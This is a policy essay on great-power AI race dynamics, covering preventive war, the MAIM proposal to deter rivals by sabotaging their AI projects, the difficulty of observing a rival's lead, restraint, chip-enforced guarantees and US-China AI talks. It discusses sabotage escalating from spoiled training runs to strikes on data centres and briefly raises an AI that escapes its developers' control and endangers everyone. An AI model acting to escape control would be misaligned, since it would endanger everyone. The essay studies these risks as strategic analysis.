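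Governments do not consistently act as if a short lag would be fatal. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Yet the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but they warn that it might feel forced to start if Americans keep saying that a race is under way.

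They nevertheless think a preventive war is possible. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles that did not give the Soviet Union anything like world domination. A government might take a similar risk if it saw that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war, even if neither government had planned to attack the other's data centres.

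Mistakes about relative strength could have the same effect. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might go into a crisis believing they would win. One side might already have secretly hacked the other's command systems. In his 1995 article, Fearon treats such private information as a separate cause of war that can operate even when power is not shifting.

The speed Drexler had in mind gives a government a reason to strike first but leaves it little time to do so. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days after Kennedy saw the photographs. A government that discovered an intelligence explosion one day before it ended would have to recognise what was happening, choose a target and accept the risk of nuclear war in less time than Kennedy's advisers needed to agree on a blockade. It would probably do nothing, or do something its armed forces had planned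 long before. To have a realistic chance of stopping its rival, it would have to attack weeks or months earlier, based on a forecast, when its leaders would find the danger hardest to believe.

AI might make some of these problems easier to solve. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements, reduce misjudgements in a crisis, and perhaps let countries make binding commitments. Binding commitments would address Fearon's problem directly, because a rising state could credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. But the promise would have to be in force before the shift in power began, and rivals would have to trust the system that enforced it.

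A worried government also has options other than waiting or going to war. For example, it could try to slow its rival with a cyberattack, which would carry much less risk of nuclear retaliation than bombing a data centre. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether a cyberattack would work.

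## Deterrence by sabotage and the difficulty of seeing a rival's lead

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state seeking sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, and therefore has much less reason to try.

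The trigger for sabotage is a rival's approach to superintelligence, especially an *intelligence recursion*, their term for AI research and development that runs without people. They think such a project threatens other states either way, because a rival that keeps control of its AI can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for the public, describes a scenario in which China reaches this point first and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond similarly to an American project. Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first, but it could still try to stop another country from doing so.

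The sabotage would escalate in steps. Governments already spy on each other's AI programmes. The next step would be covert operations that spoil training runs, followed by cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Each step is meant to show the rival how alarmed the saboteur is and give the rival a chance to stop. The paper also recommends building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would put fewer civilians at risk.

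The paper says the great powers are already approaching this condition, so its proposals are mostly ways to make an existing danger more manageable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why in a reply to critics. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when little is at stake. The most advanced AI projects need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would take a long time and slow research.

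Iranian attacks in March 2026 showed that data centres are vulnerable to physical attack. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, causing fires and power outages. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that hit nearby. The Intercept (2026) describes these as the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history. They are weak evidence for MAIM, because Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, hit buildings in countries without nuclear weapons, and was not trying to stop anybody's AI research.

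### Acting before the rival succeeds

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. If a country's submarines survive, it can retaliate an hour or a week later, and the threat works either way. MAIM threatens to make the rival's project fail, so sabotage must happen before the rival has an AI that can protect its own data centres or disarm its enemies.

Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In the terms used here it is preventive, because the saboteur fears what its rival will be able to do later. The comparison also somewhat understates the risk of retaliation, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

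In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and a very likely and devastating response. They think MAIM falls short on both, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur, because sabotage can make a project keep failing even if nobody knows the cause. They add that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

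This answer works well for sabotage that succeeds at once, but poorly for the early steps of the escalation, which are supposed to be warnings. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and a government that does not know it has been warned will not change course. To get the warning across, the saboteur has to reveal itself, which makes retaliation more likely.

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that nuclear deterrence was stable during the Cold War because neither side could get away with striking first. He objects that MAIM reverses this by requiring both sides to remain able and willing to strike first.

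### How long governments take

For sabotage to work, a government's spies must notice the rival's progress, its analysts must understand what they are looking at, its leaders must decide to act, and the attack must take effect, all before the rival gains its advantage. Governments have rarely done this quickly:

- The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from it five days later, but President Truman did not announce the test until 23 September, after scientists had checked the evidence. The whole process took 25 days.
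- An American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Kennedy announced a blockade on 22 October, eight days later.
- Israel obtained photographs of the inside of Syria's secret reactor in March 2007 and bombed it in September, about six months later.

The Syrian reactor was the only one of these that ended in a preventive attack, and it took by far the longest.

Under the growth formula, if a lag of L leaves a tenfold gap, the leader's capability grows by a factor of 10^(t/L) while its rival spends time t deciding.

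| Lag that leaves a tenfold gap | Leader's growth in 8 days | Leader's growth in 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 1.8 times | 6.8 times |
| 1 week | 14 times | 3,700 times |
| 1 day | 100 million times | 10^25 times |

A government as quick as Kennedy's could still act in time if the dangerous lag were a month, because the leader would not yet have doubled its capability. The figures in the bottom row are impossible in practice, because the leader would reach whatever ceiling applies long before the other side's advisers agreed on a response.

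David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. The evidence on AI research so far favours them, since training a large model alone usually takes weeks or months. But their reply depends on growth being slower than Drexler feared. If growth were as fast as he feared, a government that waited for the recursion to start before deciding on sabotage would almost certainly be too late.

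As a fallback, states could agree on an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a warning. This would give them more time to respond, but the rival's project would look less dangerous at that point and more like ordinary research. A government could instead authorise an attack in advance and leave only the final order to be given, or even let a computer give it. This would save days of deliberation, but it would also remove the chance to discover a mistake during that time.

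The effect of sabotage also depends on how far apart the two countries are. If an attack sets the leader back by 30 days, an attacker that was four months behind still trails by about three months, one that was a month behind draws level, and one that was a day behind now leads by 29 days. In the last case, the victim has the same reason to sabotage the attacker in return. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a way to maintain some balance of power, whereas Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr call the threat "unilateral and coercive" in a RAND commentary. When the gap is only a day, both descriptions could apply to the same attack, because stopping the leader would also put the saboteur in front.

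### What a rival can and cannot see

Satellites can photograph data centres, whose cooling equipment and power supply give a rough idea of how many chips they hold. Spies can count chip shipments, follow researchers' careers and notice when well-known scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

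Such signs show how much a country is investing in AI and roughly where, but not how well its models work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on signs such as computing power, chips and data centres. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways to learn from data could matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. A recursion might not need new chips, and satellite images cannot distinguish a data centre whose models are designing their successors from one whose models are answering customers.

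Drexler had noticed the problem by 1986, when he wrote that no one could rule out that some laboratory was near a breakthrough. The problem would have been worse for assemblers than for AI, because the first assembler might appear in any of thousands of ordinary chemistry laboratories, while the most advanced AI research needs buildings that are hard to hide.

An intelligence agency could know a laboratory's lead to within a month and still watch the wrong rival. OpenAI developed the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Before releasing it, the company told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, as The Washington Times (2025) reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the method about five months later, in January 2025. OpenAI's estimate was about right, but according to the company's Katrina Mulligan,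 the surprise was that the first laboratory to catch up was Chinese.

Public tests also give only a rough measure of a rival's lead, because their margins of error can span several months of progress. Governments and companies may also have unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap between the United States and China may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest, because some Chinese models are not public.

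Arnold thinks China has the easier task. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced AI, and their security is poor. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to the state, although many publish their models' weights, which tells outsiders a lot about the models they choose to release. If he is right, China would know more about American progress than the United States would know about China's, and the United States would have more reason to fear what it was missing.

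More surveillance of rival programmes would help, and an article in TIME calls for it. But a spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can usually also steal its secrets. The country being spied on cannot tell whether the spy came to observe or to steal, and may assume the worst. A country that fears sabotage also has a motive to hide its progress and spread false reports of failure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that verification, such as inspections of data centres, will eventually replace some of this spying. Arnold worries that the tools for verification may arrive only after AI has passed the critical point.

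### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

A government watching a rival can attack a harmless project or miss a real breakthrough. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. In his example of a miss, they don't learn of a powerful new model design until China has superintelligence.

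More time reduces both missed breakthroughs and false alarms. Suppose each intelligence report is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not there is a breakthrough, and the reports are independent. A government that acts on a single report will miss 20 percent of real breakthroughs and raise a false alarm in 20 percent of harmless cases. If it waits for three reports and goes with the majority, both rates fall to about 10 percent, and with five reports they fall to about 6 percent.

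The results are worse if real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 scares are real. A government that acted on one report would carry out 23 attacks, 19 of them on harmless projects, and would miss one real breakthrough. If it waited for five reports before deciding, it would attack about ten times, and five or six of those attacks would hit harmless projects. If one report arrives each week, a government with five weeks can wait for all five, but a government with one day may have to act without even one new report.

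In reality, the reports would often not be independent. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials cited several sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but the claim came mainly from one defector, who had made it up. The war also showed that a false alarm can lead to a full invasion, even after months of public debate.

Fear makes a government less willing to wait. Suppose it thinks that missing a breakthrough would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project. If it must choose now, attacking is the better choice whenever it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 10 percent, although an attack at that threshold would be a mistake nine times out of ten. If it thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. If it had a month to decide, it could wait a week and check the evidence again. A short lag removes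 that option, so the government must act on weak evidence or risk a fatal miss.

Arnold describes how this could reinforce itself. Each side suspects the other will attack if it believes a breakthrough is near, so each has a reason to attack before the other becomes convinced. Schelling described the same reciprocal fear between people with guns.

Nuclear powers have had false alarms too, and some lasted only minutes. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles, and stood down. They could rule out an attack this way because missiles in flight are physical objects that several kinds of sensor can detect independently. No comparable sensors exist for an intelligence recursion, and a second satellite photograph of the same data centre would not show what the chips inside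 were doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but deny that this problem is particular to MAIM. They argue that any race to superintelligence would produce the same fears, and that clear warnings and shared information would reduce them. They are right about the fears, but it is less clear that a policy of sabotage reduces them. Such a policy also means that agencies keep attacks ready and leaders have promised to use them, so an analyst's mistake can do more damage.

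### Red lines and escalation

In the MIRI critique *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis explains that deterrence normally requires a state to communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to imposing consequences on anyone who crosses it. Abecassis finds that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion is a red line. If a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation with no human involvement, they think sabotage would clearly be justified. They also argue that a line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

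The grid is a less reassuring example than it seems, because everyone would know within seconds if it failed, and the only doubt would be about the response. With AI, outsiders may also be unsure whether a rival has crossed the line, and the rival may be unsure too. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, though it is not fully autonomous in any area. Foreign governments know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Full autonomy might arrive one kind of task at a time, with no single date on which the recursion began.

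Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller doubt that states could carry out the threat of sabotage. As Mazarr summarises their commentary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have a shorter target list in mind, the few enormous data centres that can train the most advanced models. The right list depends on what the attacker wants to stop. Destroying one or two buildings could interrupt a training run, but it is harder to stop AI systems from doing research, because they could move to other data centres that normally serve customers.

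Even an attack on a single building inside a nuclear power could lead to war. The RAND commentary warns that each side would watch the other's AI research "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a series of small, deliberate steps is safer than a sudden, unannounced attack. This is plausible when the steps are weeks apart. In Drexler's case there is no time for gradual escalation, and a government trying to stop its rival might have to start with the most violent step.

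Mazarr also questions whether there will be a single moment to react to. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, through many small advances in different fields, which would make a sudden bid for total dominance unlikely. If so, states would have less reason for sabotage, but they would also find it harder to say which advance justified it. He concedes that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden jump might still attack.

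### When the prize is very large

A large enough prize can make the threat of sabotage ineffective. Suppose success would be worth V to a state, and sabotage would leave it worse off by C than if it had never tried. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the state can expect (1 − s)V − sC from trying. It is deterred only if

s > V/(V + C)

To deter a rival, sabotage has to work at least 91 percent of the time if the prize is 100 and the loss is 10, and 99 percent of the time if the prize is 1,000. Nuclear retaliation can deter at a much lower probability because the loss is so large. If the loss were 1,000 and the prize 100, a 9 percent chance of suffering it would be enough.

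The RAND commentary argues, in effect, that C is close to zero. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that stops an AI programme voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, because the programme is gone in both cases. A state that thinks this way has little to lose by continuing its programme, so only near-certain sabotage would deter it.

Near-certainty is hard to achieve. If there is a 90 percent chance that a government notices the rival's breakthrough, a 90 percent chance that it then decides in time, and a 90 percent chance that the attack works, sabotage succeeds only 73 percent of the time. Shortening the lag reduces the first two chances and makes the leader more likely to finish before the attack arrives. The RAND commentary stresses this last point, because a state that reaches superintelligence first could block the attack.

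Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Repeated smaller interventions would make the attempt more expensive, which raises C. The threat might also push the state towards slower and less risky methods than a recursion, or force it to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. If it refused all talks and kept fortifying the data centres, its rivals would have much better evidence of its intentions. All of this could help against a programme that takes years, but if the programme takes a day, the state would not have time to become poorer, change its methods or reveal its intentions.

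### Planning to recognise a Chinese breakthrough

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wants the American government to start working on the problem now. In his August 2026 report for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, he recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. He also proposes a scenario exercise to explore when and how Washington might try to keep China from building AGI.

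On 3 September, at an online event about the report, Stokes called on agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to consider what intelligence they would need before taking such action. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*, the measures under discussion ranged from espionage to military strikes on data centres. The passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* are more careful than some headlines, which made this sound like a call to attack. Stokes writes that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that bombing would be the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

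Deciding beforehand what would count as convincing evidence makes sense even if one opposes every form of attack. Officials would do some of the analysis before a crisis, which may leave no time for it, and they might learn how little they would know in one. RAND has run similar exercises. In those that *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes, participants face an acute crisis over advanced AI and work out its implications with a simulated National Security Advisor. But Stokes's own report allows that the emergence of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case the agencies could prepare a list of warning signs and never see any of them clearly.

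Discussing such plans in public can also provoke a rival and encourage it to be more secretive. The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* responded within a day with *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial that calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and suggests that Stokes's ideas could become official American policy. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. This early reaction suggests otherwise, although an editorial is not a government decision and such newspapers exist partly to express outrage. A Chinese planner who took the editorial seriously would probably recommend more secrecy and better-protected data centres, which would leave American analysts with even less information.

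## Keeping a lead, showing restraint or developing jointly

Sabotage can stop a rival only if somebody notices the breakthrough in time. In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler looked for policies that governments could adopt years before a breakthrough, beginning with ways to stop the research. If individual scientists refused to do it, others would take their places. A democracy could ban it at home, but a more repressive state would then take the lead. A worldwide ban would avoid that problem, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it because a laboratory working towards assemblers can look much like one that studies proteins. Conquest could in theory enforce a ban everywhere, but the conqueror would first have to defeat a nuclear power.

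Fast technology makes a ban especially hard to rely on. Suppose twenty countries sign one, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme that inspectors miss. The chance that none does so in ten years is 0.98^200, or less than 2 percent. If the technology is slow, the other countries may still have years to catch up once they discover the cheat, but if a day's lag is fatal, they may discover it too late.

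Drexler took joint development seriously even though he was writing during the Cold War. In arms control each side tries to hold the other back, while partners in an engineering project want the same result and can discuss it using mathematics and diagrams. American and Soviet spacecraft had docked in orbit in 1975, and he thought technical cooperation had proved at least as easy as arms control. Sharing tools and results would also shorten any lag. But a shared laboratory would not stop either government from running a secret one, and equality alone would leave both sides in the position of his two gunmen.

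His own plan combined several of these ideas. The democracies should keep a lead large enough to let them be careful, and use the extra time to build defences. They should avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory, keep their institutions as open as the work allowed, and invite the Soviet Union to take part even if it would probably refuse. He expected Soviet leaders would then see no advantage in attacking.

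### A comfortable lead, seen from the other side

The lead has to last at least as long as the careful work takes. Suppose the leader wants thirty days to study its first assemblers in sealed laboratories, which Drexler imagined as tiny containers that destroy their contents if opened. The leader could also use those thirty days to grow, and the table shows how far ahead it would then be.

| Doubling time | Gap after a thirty-day lead |
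|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 2 |
| 1 week | About 20 |
| 1 day | About a billion |

If replicators double every four months, the rival has little to fear from a thirty-day lead, whatever the leader intends, but if they double daily, the same lead could let the leader do almost anything until it ran out of supplies. The conditions that make a one-day lag fatal therefore also make a month's lead terrifying to the rival. A cautious leader would not use its lead that way, but the rival has to take this on trust.

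The plan also works for only one side. Drexler assumed that the democracies were ahead and should stay there. A Soviet reader who accepted his reasoning would have concluded that the Soviet Union needed a comfortable lead of its own, and if both sides follow this advice, they end up in a race.

### Active shields

Drexler hoped to escape the problem with *active shields*, automated defences with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. Against hostile replicators, small machines would find and destroy intruders, somewhat as an immune system does. He wanted national defence to become more like a bank vault, which protects its contents without threatening the neighbours.

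A shield has to be ready before the weapons it is meant to stop. If it takes six months to build and the rival is one month behind, the leader will be exposed for five months after the rival gets its own replicators. With a lead of one day, the shield would have to be finished within a day of the first assembler starting work. Design-ahead could help, but nobody could test the design beforehand. Drexler compared developing shields to running both sides of an arms race in a laboratory, which means the builders would need hostile replicators to practise on. A foreign intelligence agency that learned of this would probably doubt that the programme was defensive.

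Even a shield that cannot attack anything may threaten a rival. If it protects only one country, it weakens every other country's threat of retaliation, as Gubrud's deep shelters would. To avoid threatening anyone, a shield would therefore have to cover both sides, and the side that received it from the other would need to know that it had no hidden off switch.

The United States made a similar offer in 1986, the year Drexler's book came out. President Reagan wanted a missile defence based partly in space, and at the Reykjavik summit that October he told Mikhail Gorbachev that he would share it. Gorbachev answered that he could not take the offer seriously when the Americans would not even share milking machines. The talks broke down over the missile defence.

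Others doubted the shields themselves. In an essay on Nanotechnology Now (2004), a writer who had researched the subject for his book *Nano* called the concept "seemingly suicidal", but admitted that it was easier to reject than to replace. A later book chapter, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, takes up the idea as "multipolar active shields", which, as the name suggests, would not depend on a single leading power.

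### How Drexler's views changed

When the anniversary edition came out in 2006, the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States had no military equal. In a new opening letter, Drexler recommended desktop factories instead of tiny replicators, but he did not discuss the danger of falling a day behind again. He wrote that advances in machine intelligence still depended on new ideas.

His later books put more weight on cooperation. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he argued that cheap, plentiful production would weaken some of states' reasons to compete, especially over resources. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that people direct, rather than as one machine with aims of its own. Around the same time, he began to speak of "Paretotopia", a future in which everyone gains so much that fighting over how to divide the gains makes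 little sense. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

For example, suppose two states can share 10,000 units of wealth equally or fight for all of it, and the loser of a war keeps one unit. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in wealth is worth one point to a government. Sharing is then worth 3.7 points to each side, and a war is worth 4 points multiplied by the chance of winning. A state gains by fighting only if it is more than 92 percent sure of victory. With 100 units to divide, the threshold would be 85 percent.

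Abundance therefore helps restrain a state that might lose, but does much less to restrain one with a decisive strategic advantage, which would expect to win almost every time. It also does not reassure a government that fears for its survival more than it wants wealth.

Drexler continues in this direction in his 2025 and 2026 essays for his newsletter *AI Prospects*. He explores how advanced AI could help rivals to build defences that outsiders can verify, and to find arrangements that make all of them more secure. He keeps his 1986 idea of a defence that cannot attack, but no longer centres his strategy on a lead by the democracies.

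### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a proposal closer to Drexler's original one. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes slowing AI progress while democracies stay ahead. The Indian news agency ANI lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

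A leader that slows down on its own uses up its lead. If it advances at a fraction f of its rival's pace, then

time until the rival catches up = lead/(1 − f)

A company with a four-month lead could stop for four months, work at half its rival's pace for eight, or work at three-quarters of that pace for sixteen. Any of these would give it useful time to test a model. A company with a one-day lead could work at half pace for only two days. The proposal therefore suits the leads of several months that now seem to separate the best American and Chinese models, but not the situation Drexler feared.

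The leader gets more time if its rival slows down too. This may happen without any agreement if the rival depends on copying the leader's models. The leader can also hold the rival back by denying it chips. On 16 November 2026, the American Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If such rules held China to three-quarters of the American pace, American companies could slow down by a quarter and keep their lead indefinitely. Beijing, however, would see this more as an attempt to stay ahead than as caution.

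If both sides slow down by agreement, the benefit is greater. Suppose capability doubles every day and one side trails by a day. If both slow to a thirtieth of that speed, the leader is still twice as capable, but the lag is thirty days. Each government has a month instead of a day to check its intelligence, talk to the other side and decide what to do. The follower remains behind, however, so it will agree only if it prefers that position to a fast race that it might win.

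China may not prefer that. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. There are American critics too. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

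### Making restraint believable

A leader could instead keep its full lead and try to convince others that it will not abuse that lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as choosing not to threaten the existence of rival states, even after acquiring AI that would make doing so easy. They want to rule out *trampling*, their term for using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival.

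Restraint, as Patell and Guest define it, is for a country that may already have the advantage. It excludes keeping a balance of AI capabilities and refraining from building superintelligence, because those policies would prevent the advantage from arising. Patell and Guest are concerned with what rivals might believe, and do not claim that restraint is the best option or even that such an advantage is possible.

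A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Each doubt lowers the perceived danger. Suppose a government would start a preventive war if it put the risk of being trampled above 10 percent. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, it will hold back as long as it puts the chance that the United States would then trample it below 40 percent. Once it is sure of the first two points, it will hold back only if it puts that chance below 10 percent. The rival therefore needs more reassurance about American intentions as the breakthrough approaches.

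Patell and Guest give two reasons why reassurance is difficult. The first, which they call the *power shift problem*, is that a country's good behaviour today is little evidence of how it will behave when nobody can resist it. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that even intentions a rival trusts today can change, because the country gets new leaders or because the old ones begin to enjoy their power.

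A public promise has both weaknesses. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 1,000 and would lose 50 in reputation by breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. For the promise to distinguish the two, the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed 1,000. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a country that has been dominated may not get the chance.

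They have more hope for *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that make trampling very difficult or impossible and so do not depend on good intentions. Possible restraint measures they list include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, building hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who may start a war. Active shields are among the more speculative mechanisms. Rivals would have to be able to check such measures, because a rule in a company's published document is worth little if the armed forces run a version of the model without it.

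Patell and Guest point out that a government may have to answer for technology owned by private companies, because rivals may see little difference between that technology and the government's own. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat human champions at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. Patell and Guest answer the objection that reassurance is a concession by arguing that the United States would benefit from avoiding a war, and that it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

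A very short lag makes restraint easier in one respect. If growth stops at a ceiling, the follower catches up about one lag later, so a leader one day ahead has to be trustworthy for only about a day. Patell and Guest say more generally that restraint needs to last only until the strategic situation changes. Without a ceiling, restraint may have to last indefinitely.

When two countries are that close, neither knows which will be first. The United States and China would both have a reason to accept limits on the winner, since either might lose. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has less reason to accept them. The best time to make a binding agreement is therefore while the race is still close, although each side may then think it can win.

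### Guarantees built into chips

A binding agreement needs something to enforce it. In *Part III* of a series on *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider whether AI chips themselves could do so. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could prove facts about what the chip had done and limit what it could do in future. The uses they discuss include balance-of-power guarantees, which would keep one country from getting too far ahead, and sovereignty guarantees, which would protect countries from AI-enabled domination.

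For instance, American and Chinese chips might block the training of any model above an agreed size until both governments had approved the next step. One country could still be a day or a month ahead, but it would have to stop at the limit, which would give the other time to catch up.

Both governments would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough, and a foreign design might contain a hidden weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Rivals could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this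 duplication might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 percent of a chip's cost, which they do not consider prohibitive.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. One proposal is to examine a random thousandth of the finished devices in great detail. If the examination always recognises a compromised device, a larger batch of compromised devices is more likely to be caught.

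| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would thus work fairly well against a plan to train a huge model on thousands of compromised chips, but it would do almost nothing against an attempt to steal a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device might be enough. They also propose other safeguards, such as independent testing of every guarantee processor and random allocation of devices to customers, so that a buyer could not count on getting a particular batch.

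A guarantee processor can report only on its own chip, so it cannot prove that a country has no secret stock of ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie would deal with this by registering chip factories and data centres, tracking chips from production onwards and having intelligence agencies look for cheating. They accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would remain, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

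The faster capability grows, the less time inspectors have to find a secret stock of chips. Suppose a country hides 5 percent of its computing power, and its capability on those chips starts at 5 percent of what the agreement allows. That capability must double about 4.3 times to reach the limit, which gives inspectors about seventeen months if it doubles every four months, but only a little over four days if it doubles daily. Better algorithms would also let a country do more with a smaller stock. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about 40 in five years, so the limits would have to change as well.

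Chips that enforce a rule have an advantage over inspectors who report violations, because the chips prevent forbidden programs from running. Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter detectable cheating by threatening to retaliate. This works if the cheater gains little before anyone responds, but the threat of a sanction a month later would not deter a country that could win in a day. Enforcement by chips could be fast enough for Drexler's case, but it would need nearly complete coverage before growth sped up, and it would do nothing about an assembler in a chemistry laboratory.

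### Talks between the United States and China

The two countries have begun to talk about AI, though not yet about limits of this kind. They held their first official exchange under the present arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, as the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. After President Xi's state visit later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while China kept the usual name,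 artificial intelligence.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that this meeting would advance the dialogue, but officials also planned a separate session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gives the session's date as the 27th. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

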